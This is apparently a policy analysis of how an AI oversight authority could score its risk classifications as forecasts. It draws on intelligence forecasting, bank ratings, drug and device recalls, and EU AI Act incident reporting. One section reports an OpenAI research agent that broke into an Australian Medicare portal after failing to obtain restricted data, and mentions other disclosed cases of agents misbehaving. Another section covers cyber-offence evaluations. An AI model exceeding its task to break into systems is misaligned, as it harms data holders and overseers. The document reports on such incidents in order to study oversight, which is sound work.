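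Pooling also assumes that incidents are independent. Dozens of products may run on the same general-purpose model, and one bad update could cause incidents in all of them. The authority would learn little more about its classifiers from forty incidents with one cause than from a single incident, so it should group systems by underlying model before counting incidents.

Forecasting intermediate events, which happen more often than serious harm and tend to come before it, gives the authority more events to score. Examples are an upheld complaint, a correction that the provider issues for a safety reason, and an inspection finding that staff never override the system. If one of these happens to 30% of systems, twenty forecasts will yield about six events instead of two. But the authority has to check from its pooled files that the intermediate event precedes harm, or its staff will learn to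 predict events that don't help them predict harm.

An oversight body could also ask classifiers to predict the verdict of two later reviewers who do not know the system's risk tier. This would cover harm that nobody reports, but it would measure agreement with the reviewers rather than how dangerous the system is.

Comparisons between classifiers are fair only if they forecast the same systems. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that a weather forecaster can get a good Brier score more easily in Phoenix, where the weather hardly varies, than in St. Louis. Likewise, a classifier who handles spam filters will outscore one who handles policing software. The authority can give both classifiers the same thirty files each year and also score a simple rule on them, such as predicting the average rate for each area.

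### What intelligence agencies found when they kept score

The best record of officials scoring their own forecasts comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports from March 2005 to December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the government's strategic intelligence unit. The analysts gave each forecast a number from 0 to 10 in internal drafts but left the numbers out of the finished reports. Managers reviewed the judgments. Two experts from outside the unit then determined what had happened, and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

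This gave Mandel and Barnes 1,514 numerical forecasts with clear outcomes. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of them, and their Brier score was 0.074. Forecasting the average rate for every event would have scored 0.240, which is the variance, and the analysts' discrimination accounted for 76% of that. The classifier who said 10% for all twenty systems scored 0.09, which looks nearly as good as the Canadian result but reflects no discrimination. An AI authority that publishes a Brier score should publish the variance next to it.

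The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they rated as likely happened more often than they forecast, and unlikely ones less often. Mandel and Barnes tested a correction that moved each forecast to a more extreme point on the same scale, for instance from 7.5 to 9 out of 10. This reduced the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They warn other organizations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. The scale would also need changing for AI, because its lowest step above zero was 10%, and most systems in a low tier are probably well below that.

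In a 2014 reply, Tetlock and Mellers doubted that the result would generalize. They noted that 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year and that more than half scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. Experts also rated the questions' difficulty after the events, when hindsight could distort the ratings. Mandel and Barnes tested the point about easy questions in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They could score 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the analysts' skill.

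The US evidence comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the government's intelligence research agency, to find out which methods improve forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania group, won. Over two years, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports that some people forecast better than others and that these differences were surprisingly stable over time. Forecasters with higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds did better.

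The project also tested factors that an employer can control. Training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy, as did working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* puts the gain from teams at roughly 10%. The organizers also put the best forecasters from one year into elite teams for the next, a practice called tracking. Tetlock and Mellers report that the best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts over similar time frames.

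An AI authority can copy the training and the teams directly, but tracking is harder to copy. The participants all answered questions from the same pool, which made it possible to compare them, and they made about 200 forecasts each, including updates. A classifier who handles 50 systems a year would need four years to make that many, and would probably see too few incidents to stand out.

Stastny and Lehner compared ordinary written reports with a prediction market, in which US intelligence staff traded shares in forecasts and the price served as the group's probability. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each the consensus of several agencies' analysts, and posted them as questions on the market. The reports gave no numerical probabilities, so five other experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.302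 for the market and 0.416 for the reports.

The market's apparent win doesn't settle whether markets beat analysts. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalyzed the data and found that the readers' own opinions had probably influenced the forecasts they inferred from the reports. Readers who were good forecasters seemed to infer more accurate forecasts. The readers' personal forecasts, made before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188.

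Readers can interpret probabilities expressed in words very differently. Of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, 22 produced estimates that differed by 50 percentage points or more, even though the readers were senior analysts working from the same carefully edited text. Phrases such as "limited risk" or "unlikely to cause significant harm" in a classification file would probably be at least as ambiguous, so an authority can't count on recovering the probabilities later.

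### Swinging between opposite errors

According to Tetlock and Mellers, intelligence analysts learn to protect themselves from blame by writing forecasts vague enough to fit any outcome. Critics blamed the US intelligence agencies for missing the signs of the September 11, 2001 attacks, and then for reading too much into the evidence when they concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency that has just missed a threat lowers its threshold for warnings, gets a reputation for false alarms, and raises the threshold again, without getting any better at telling real threats from false ones.

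AI authorities face the same temptation. An authority could adopt the stricter rule from the 1,000-system example after a scandal, then drop it two years later after an industry campaign, without learning anything about which systems are dangerous. Prediction records would reveal this. If the high tier grows but discrimination stays flat, the authority has only moved its threshold.

Scores alone do not remove the political pressure. Tetlock and Mellers concede that the most accurate analyst in a tournament can expect little praise if the one event that analyst missed was World War III. The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but the public judges a missed disaster more harshly than a false alarm. They propose that analysts estimate probabilities and elected officials decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Staff classifying an AI system would estimate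 the chance that it is dangerous, and a published ratio of how bad a miss is relative to an over-classification would determine the tier. If a miss is 19 times as bad, every system with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous goes into the high tier. A minister who wants more caution can then change the ratio openly instead of pressing staff to raise their estimates.

Few agencies seem to score their forecasts routinely. Mandel and Barnes wrote in 2014 that intelligence organizations seldom keep an objective scorecard. Most analysts avoid numbers, and the agencies do not routinely track whether forecast events happen. A chapter summary in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) adds that analysts are often held accountable more for following procedure than for accuracy. After winning the tournament, the Pennsylvania group kept supplying forecasts for the US agencies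 to score. In 2019, Mandel still described the prediction market as a rare example of an intelligence agency taking up forecasting research. A long-term Canadian study, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, followed in 2021. There is little public evidence after that, and none of it shows an agency routinely scoring all its forecasts. An AI authority should assume that scoring will lapse unless a law or a budget line requires it.

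### Bank ratings as forecasts

Bank supervisors' ratings can be treated as forecasts even though they include no numerical probabilities. US supervisors give each bank a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), known as CAMELS after its six criteria: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A 5 officially means that failure is "highly probable".

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, compared these confidential ratings with the outcomes of about 10,000 banks between 2000 and 2023. Around 550 of the banks failed. In the last year before failure, 70% of their ratings were a 5 and only 7% were a 1 or a 2. Silicon Valley Bank was an exception, with a rating of 2 when it collapsed in 2023.

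The authors measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen bank that failed as riskier than a randomly chosen one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The authors compared the ratings with a model that used only figures from the banks' public accounts, such as income, funding and loan growth, and tested both on later data than the data used to build them.

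| Failure occurs | AUC of supervisors' ratings | AUC of public financial figures |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| In two to three years | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| In four to five years | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Supervisors were excellent at recognizing a bank that was about to fail but much weaker at seeing trouble several years away, where a simple formula did better. Fast loan growth was one of the best early warnings, yet supervisors rated fast-growing banks only slightly riskier. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may overlook the risk in good times, or may be reluctant to restrain a bank that looks healthy because of the economic and political consequences.

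Classifying an AI system's risk is a long-range forecast, since the system usually keeps its tier for years. An authority should therefore expect its judgment to be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. It should also test its classifiers against a formula based on plain facts, such as how fast a product is gaining users. Rapid adoption, such as a spread from ten employers to ten thousand, may be a warning sign for an AI product as rapid loan growth is for a bank, though nobody has yet shown that growth predicts harm from AI.

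Even the excellent one-year AUC of 0.96 leaves many false alarms. The ratings can identify close to 90% of failures while also flagging around 5% of the banks that survive. But only about 0.3% of banks fail in a given year, so roughly 19 out of 20 flagged banks will survive the year. The result would justify inspecting the flagged banks more, but not assuming that each one will fail.

The ratings are also poorly calibrated if one takes the official wording literally. It describes failure as "highly probable" for banks rated 5, but only about 30% of them failed within the next three years. Supervisors may deserve credit for this, because they can force a troubled bank to raise capital and so prevent the failure they predicted. But they also usually decide when to close a failing bank, so they partly cause the failures they predict.

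### Two AI ratings that outsiders checked

No AI authority has a comparable record yet, but outsiders have tested two recent risk judgments that developers made about their own AI models.

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of what it called a leap in two skills, finding weaknesses in software and exploiting them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The evidence therefore supported Anthropic's claim about exploitation.

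The evidence on the model's ability to find weaknesses was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

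Anthropic had made one claim about two abilities, and only one of the abilities clearly passed the check. The result would have been easier to interpret if Anthropic had recorded a separate forecast for each. The decision to restrict the model would be even harder to score, because a summer with few incidents would have been consistent with either an exaggerated danger or a restriction that worked.

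The second case concerns the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own risk framework, which OpenAI says a model can reach by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. In August 2026, it said of the coming Astra model only that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", as SiliconANGLE reported. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) described it as its first model to reach Critical.

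The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models on its hardest simulated company network and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. AISI wrote that the results show a rapid advance in cyber capability since April.

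The test is strong evidence that OpenAI ranked its models in the right order, but weaker evidence that Astra crossed the Critical line, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The security company Irregular also tested the earlier model and reported, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two checks support slightly different conclusions because the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" would not pass the clairvoyance test. It doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or who decides which ones are hardened.

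Both ratings describe what a model can do, which is easier to check than what will happen. A classifier at an oversight body has to forecast harm, which also depends on who uses the model and how well others defend themselves.

AISI has also published estimates that later events could contradict. It measures the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that AI models can complete reliably. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute cut the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then improved faster than that too. Over a year, the first estimate implies almost a threefold increase and the second almost a sixfold one. AISI calls such measures inexact predictors of performance. But because it had published a dated estimate,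 anyone could see within three months how far off it was and in which direction.

### Vague events, gaming and forecasts that change the outcome

Some harms are hard to define precisely, so a classifier who has to name a checkable event may pick one that is easy to define over one that matters. The Canadian experience suggests that this problem is real but manageable. About 20% of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. When Mandel and Barnes included these forecasts by assigning them intermediate outcomes, such as 0.75 for "partly happened", the Brier score worsened only from 0.074 to 0.090.

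Coding disagreements matter more when incidents are rare. If two experts disagree about one outcome in ten, as the Canadian coders did, and only one system in ten has an incident, there could be as many disagreements as incidents. An AI authority will need two people to code every apparent incident and a sample of the systems that seem to have had none.

Gaming is a more serious worry. The Brier score, where lower is better, protects against one form of it, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a classifier thinks the chance of an incident is 10%. Saying 10% gives an expected score of 0.09. Exaggerating to 30% to look vigilant gives 0.13, and saying 0% to please the provider gives 0.10. This protection disappears if the authority rewards only the best score of the year, since a classifier may then gain from extreme forecasts that occasionally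 score very well.

A classifier can earn a nearly perfect score by choosing easy events, such as always predicting that "fewer than 1,000 people will die." The authority can prevent this by having someone else write the events, ideally from a standard list for each area, so that predictions for all hiring tools, for example, use the same events. Providers can also game the system if they know the authority is watching for upheld complaints, because they may settle complaints privately before anyone rules on them. The authority should therefore keep the chosen event confidential until the period ends and include at least one event that the provider can't control.

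The hardest problem is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of September 11: if someone in an intelligence agency had had usable information about the attacks, they would not have happened, and the warning would have looked wrong. Similarly, a classifier who gives a system a 30% chance of causing harm may prompt an inspection that fixes the fault. The Canadian unit largely avoided this problem because its analysts neither made policy nor intervened, and because Mandel and Barnes left out "if X, then Y" forecasts. An AI authority, however, intervenes on the basis of its own forecasts.

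The authority can limit the damage to its scores by logging every action that a forecast triggers and scoring those systems separately. Because it never has enough inspectors, it can also choose by lot which systems with the same forecast to inspect early. If ten systems each have a 20% forecast and the lot selects five, the authority can still use the other five to check whether 20% was about right. Over the years, the gap between the two groups will show how much harm the inspections prevent. Delaying inspections for this purpose is acceptable for modest risks, but not for a system with a 60% chance of serious harm. The authority will therefore know least about how well calibrated its highest forecasts are.

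## Finding dangerous systems in the low tier

A prediction record is useful only if the authority later learns what happened. This is hardest in the low tier, because usually only high-tier systems must be monitored after sale. In the running example, 15 of the 800 low-tier systems are dangerous, and nobody knows which. The authority can learn about them from mandatory incident reports, data that others already collect, and its own checks of randomly chosen systems.

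### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to tell the authorities about any serious incident. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
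- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It must do so no later than 15 days after the provider or the system's user becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure. The provider may file an incomplete report first if a complete one follows.

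Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems. Suppose a tool that ranks job applicants is in the low tier because its provider called it preparatory, and it rejects people over fifty for a year. The provider has no duty to report this under Article 73. Under-classifying a system therefore also removes a reporting duty that would have helped reveal the error.

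The reporting duty in Article 73 has no practical effect yet, even for high-risk systems. Its chapter has applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission's guidance on reporting was due in August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, but had still not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress after the July 2026 amendment (*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

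Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These reports may reveal some problems in the low tier, since many low-tier products run on such models. But the reports focus on the model, so the authority would still have to work out which product caused the harm and who classified it.

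### Why silence proves little

Suppose the law did require reports from the low tier. Suppose also that each of the 15 dangerous systems has a 20% chance of causing a serious incident each year, and that one incident in ten is reported to the authority. There would be about three serious incidents a year (15 × 0.2), but the authority would receive only about one report every three years.

Each system has a 2% chance of producing a report in a year (0.2 × 0.1). If the systems are independent, an authority that has wrongly placed 15 dangerous systems in the low tier has a 74% chance (0.98¹⁵) of receiving no reports about them that year.

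A year without reports is weak evidence that the low tier holds no dangerous systems. An authority that began the year thinking it equally likely that the tier held 15 dangerous systems or none should end it putting the chance of 15 at 42%.

| Share of incidents that reach the authority | Chance of a year with no report |
|---|---|
| One in ten | 74% |
| Half | 21% |
| All | 4% |

Better reporting helps much more than waiting longer. If half of all incidents reach the authority, one year with no reported incidents is about as informative as five such years when only a tenth do. But even perfect reporting finds only the systems that have already done harm, and in an average year 12 of the 15 would have caused no serious incident.

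The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and no one has measured the true share for AI. AI medical devices offer a rough check. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched FDA incident reports and the safety notices that makers had published in 18 European countries for 903 AI devices on the FDA's list, 43 of which had a recall.

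| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| At least one report or notice | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| None | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with a report or notice were ten times as likely to be recalled as devices with neither, so an authority should take a report seriously. Yet 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither. Ren and colleagues matched records by maker and device name, so they may have missed some reports, but 22 of 43 is still a large share for a field where makers must report by law.

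### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's other incidents

An incident can also stay hidden because neither the victim nor the AI's developer has noticed it. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent the task of researching medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

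| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
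| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now heard | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of the breach | 97 |

The direct harm seems to have been small. SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage". But Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been affected.

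More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had found the breach, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that part. A 15-day limit like the AI Act's would have helped with the rest. Counted from 12 August, it would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The Act might not have covered the agent even in Europe, because it exempts most research and testing on systems that are not yet on the market. As an internal tool, the agent also had no risk tier to correct, so an authority should leave such cases out of its count of classification errors.

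OpenAI found the breach by searching the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age reports. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Outsiders can't calculate a rate from these cases, because the total depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched and which cases it counted. But the method is worth copying. When an authority learns of a fault in one product, it could ask the providers of similar low-tier products to search their own logs for the same fault.

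### Tracing a report back to a classification

An authority can use an incident report to correct a system's risk classification only if it can link the report to that classification. The European Commission's draft reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has most of the fields needed to do this, but not all.

| What the report needs | What the authority can do with it | On the draft EU form? |
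|---|---|---|
| The system's registration number | Find the classification file and the prediction record | Yes |
| The software version at the time of the incident | See whether it is the version that the classifier judged | Yes |
| Dates of the incident, its detection and the provider's awareness of it | Tell slow harm from slow reporting | Yes |
| The intended purpose and the actual use | Tell a wrong tier from a use that nobody declared | Purpose only |
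| The general-purpose model underneath | Group incidents that have one cause | No separate field |
| How many people the system is used on | Calculate a rate | No, only how many users the incident affected |
| The provider's view of whether its risk assessment still holds | Decide whether to reopen the classification | Yes |

The complaint form does not need a field for the tier or the reasons behind it, because the authority can use the registration number to look up both. This works for high-risk systems and for those whose providers used the Article 6(3) filter, since both are registered in the EU database. A product has no registration number if its provider concluded that it falls outside Annex III. For those products, the authority would need to match complaints by provider, product name and version, and it should assign its own number when the first complaint arrives.

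Matching incidents by hand is error-prone even when the facts are public. The *Government of Australia* page in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incidents, dates the Medicare breach to 18 June, while the Australian documents date it to the early hours of 19 June. The difference is probably due to time zones, but a program that matched incidents by date would record two breaches.

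A provider can file the form without admitting that its system caused the harm, and it may later file a final report that classes the incident as non-reportable and gives its reasons. The authority should keep these reports too, because incidents that a provider has dismissed individually may show a pattern when compared.

### Using data that others already collect

Outcome tracking means continually collecting records of incidents, recalls and complaints and linking them to the original classification. Drug agencies have done this the longest, and they use two quite different methods.

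The older method relies on spontaneous reports. Doctors and patients in the United States may tell the FDA about a suspected side effect, and drug companies must pass on the reports they receive. Because a report exists only if somebody suspected the drug, the FDA cannot tell from these reports how many people took it without trouble, or how many fell ill without connecting the illness to the drug.

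The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, exposed this weakness. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers, so doctors who saw one had little reason to blame the drug, and it took a clinical trial to establish the link. By then the drug was widely used, and in 2003, the year before its withdrawal, it was the tenth most prescribed medicine in Canada (Lexchin, 2014, *How safe are new drugs?*).

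Counts of spontaneous reports also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to harm. In Canada, according to Lexchin, reports of adverse reactions rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, from 4,663 to 41,923 a year, while prescriptions only doubled. The share of new drugs that were eventually withdrawn stayed at about 4% throughout. Lexchin suggests that either the checks before and after approval had both stayed the same, or better detection of reactions had offset weaker checks before approval. The public data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

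The FDA's newer method, the Sentinel system, uses insurance claims and other health records of many millions of people to look for problems without waiting for anyone to become suspicious. The FDA sends a query to the insurers and health systems that hold the records. Each runs the query on its own data and returns summary counts, so the FDA can compare patients who took a drug with patients who took an alternative.

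The blood thinner dabigatran showed how each method can go wrong. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012, it checked them against the insurance data in Sentinel's pilot version and found no more bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had probably reported more bleeding with dabigatran because the drug was new. But the pilot analysis was simple and did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014, a larger FDA study of older patients found that dabigatran did cause more major bleeding in the stomach and gut than warfarin, though less in the brain. Sentinel also cannot detect unrecorded events, such as a side effect that a patient never mentions to a doctor.

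An AI authority can set up spontaneous reporting cheaply. An AI equivalent of Sentinel would be much harder to build, because an insurance claim carries a code for the drug, while a rejected job application carries no code for the software that ranked it. The authority could fill part of this gap by asking providers for lists of their customers. It could then compare changes in hiring at employers that adopted a tool with changes at employers that never did. If the share of interview invitations going to people over fifty fell in the first group and held steady in the second, the authority would have a reason to investigate the tool, even if no applicant had complained. As with dabigatran, the comparison could mislead, because employers that buy ranking software may differ from others in many ways.

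### What drug agencies learn after approval

New drugs often turn out to be riskier than the FDA knew when it approved them. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and public safety communications. Fricker reported for the medical news site ecancer that there were 123 such events, and that 30.8% of the drugs had at least one within ten years.

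Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious illness reach patients based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. Lexchin's Canadian study counted only withdrawals.

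| Study | Drugs | Actions counted | Share of drugs affected | Median time to first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 | Withdrawals, boxed warnings, safety communications | 30.8% within ten years | 4.2 years |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 | The same, plus ordinary new warnings on the label | 69.2% | 2.2 years |
| Lexchin | 528 | Withdrawals only | 4.2% | 3.5 years |

The shares differ mainly because they include different kinds of safety action. Of the 52 cancer drugs, 33 gained an ordinary new warning, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Six gained a boxed warning, four had a safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons. So at most 12 of the 52, or 23%, had an action of the kind Downing and colleagues counted. An AI authority that publishes the share of its low-tier systems with "a safety action" will have the same problem, and should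 publish the count for each kind of action.

The waiting times matter for how long an authority should keep watching. Counting harm only in the first two years would have missed more than half of the first safety actions in all three drug studies. Canada withdrew a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin more than 21 years after approving it. The review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older US study, which found that a new drug has about a 20% chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years, and that half of new boxed warnings come within seven years.

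The FDA required follow-up studies of 13 of the cancer drugs to include safety analyses, and 12 of those 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39 (62%). Part of the difference may be because the FDA asked for safety analyses of drugs it already had doubts about. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may also make harm easier to find. If so, an authority that starts monitoring its low tier should expect to find more errors at first, and should warn its minister.

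### When a later warning is not an error

A safety action after approval does not prove that the approval was wrong. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to a report on Nicholas Downing's study by MDedge, a medical news service. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Regulators who approve such a drug have judged the evidence correctly but will still have to add a warning once a million people have taken it. Downing told Pharmacy Times that the number of newly identified risks suggests the FDA takes lifelong monitoring seriously, but added that many patients take the drugs before the risks become clear.

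Other cases look more like errors. Health Canada issued serious warnings about two drugs, sitaxsentan and valdecoxib, only 20 days after approving them. Lexchin asks whether the agency already knew of the problems when it approved the drugs. The time between a decision and a warning is therefore a useful first filter. If a warning comes within weeks, the authority should check what was in the file. A warning after ten years more often reflects something nobody could have known when the authority made the decision.

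The authority has to decide separately whether an AI system now belongs in the high tier and whether the classifier should have known. Suppose the classifier put the ranking tool in the low tier with a 3% forecast of a discrimination finding, and a court makes such a finding ten months later. If the tool has not changed and the provider never tested it for age discrimination, the file already contained the warning. If an update in month eight added a new scoring model, the classifier made no mistake, but the authority needs a better way to learn about updates. The tool should move up a tier in both cases. The authority should record only the first as the classifier's error, and even then, one event forecast at 3% is weak evidence about that person's judgment.

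Most of the actions in the drug studies also left the drug on the market with a better label. Likewise, a system may still belong in the low tier after an incident that its provider fixes with a patch.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices are the only AI products with a long public record of corrections. The FDA cleared most of them through its 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, so they resemble systems in an AI authority's low tier, though the FDA still reviews each one before sale.

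| Study | AI devices | Recalled | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance |
| Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Median 1.2 years |
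| Ren and colleagues | The same 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Median 458 days |

The 60 devices in Lee's study had 182 recalls, so a few products caused many of the recalls. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of AI devices are recalled within one year and 8.2% within five. The share of recalls that came in the first year was about double what Dubin and colleagues reported for 510(k) devices in general. Faults in AI devices may show up sooner, which would make a two-year follow-up more sensible for AI than for drugs. However, many of the devices are recent, so faults that take longer to appear have not had time to do so.

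All three teams checked whether the maker had tested the device on patients or patient data before sale. Windecker and colleagues found that makers had reported a clinical study for 57% of the devices still available and 30% of the recalled ones. In Ren's table, the recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for devices without one and 7.2% where the public file did not specify. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were still 2.8 times as high for devices without validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

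The link between recalls and the lack of a clinical study weakened when Ren and colleagues adjusted for many more features of each device, including whether it had earlier problem reports. They estimated that a typical device with no such reports had a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. In their model, recalls were most strongly associated with hardware. Makers had recalled 12% of products that combine software with a physical device, but only 2% of products that are software alone. Most systems in an AI authority's low tier are software alone, so the 2% figure may be the better guide.

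Missing validation may also be a sign of something else, such as a company rushing to launch. Lee and colleagues found that publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and they suggest that investors' pressure to launch quickly could be one reason. Larger companies also sell more units, so more people could notice a fault. None of these studies can show that testing would have prevented the recalls, but an oversight body can still use the association between missing validation and recalls to decide which files to review first.

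Recall records can also help show whether a fault was there from the start. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 162 recalls of AI devices by cause. Software design accounted for 68 of them (42%), and later changes to the software for only seven. These figures suggest that most software faults were already in the product when the FDA cleared it. But manufacturers assign the causes themselves, and they were still investigating 37 of the recalls (23%). Lee and colleagues add that companies can correct software through updates they never label as recalls, so the records may omit faults introduced by updates.

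### Checking low-tier systems at random

Random checks, unlike reports and outcome data, do not depend on someone having noticed harm. The authority picks systems from the low tier at random and examines each one as if classifying it for the first time. For the hiring tool, inspectors could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age, and read the logs to see how often recruiters depart from the tool's ranking.

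Suppose the authority checks 100 of its 800 low-tier systems at random. On average it will find about two of the 15 dangerous ones (15 × 100/800). It has about a 13% chance of finding none, because each dangerous system has a seven in eight chance of being left out of the sample, and all 15 would have to be left out.

| Systems checked | Chance of finding none of the 15 | Most dangerous systems that could plausibly remain after a clean result |
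|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 45 (5.6% of the tier) |
| 100 | 13% | 22 (2.8%) |
| 200 | 1% | 10 (1.3%) |
| 400 | Under 0.01% | 4 (0.5%) |

The last column uses the usual 95% standard. If the low tier held more than 22 dangerous systems, a sample of 100 would come back clean less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, so after 100 clean checks, up to about 3% of the low tier could still be dangerous. At that level the authority would be catching only about two thirds of all dangerous systems, so 100 clean checks are not enough to show that it catches nearly all of them.

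Finding some dangerous systems in the sample gives an equally imprecise estimate. If the inspectors find two in the sample of 100, the best estimate is 16 in the whole tier, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to about 50. The authority could therefore be catching anywhere from roughly 47% to 94% of the dangerous systems, and it should publish the range along with the estimate.

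These figures apply only if inspectors recognize every dangerous system they check. If they recognize only four in five, the chance of finding none in 100 checks rises from 13% to about 20%.

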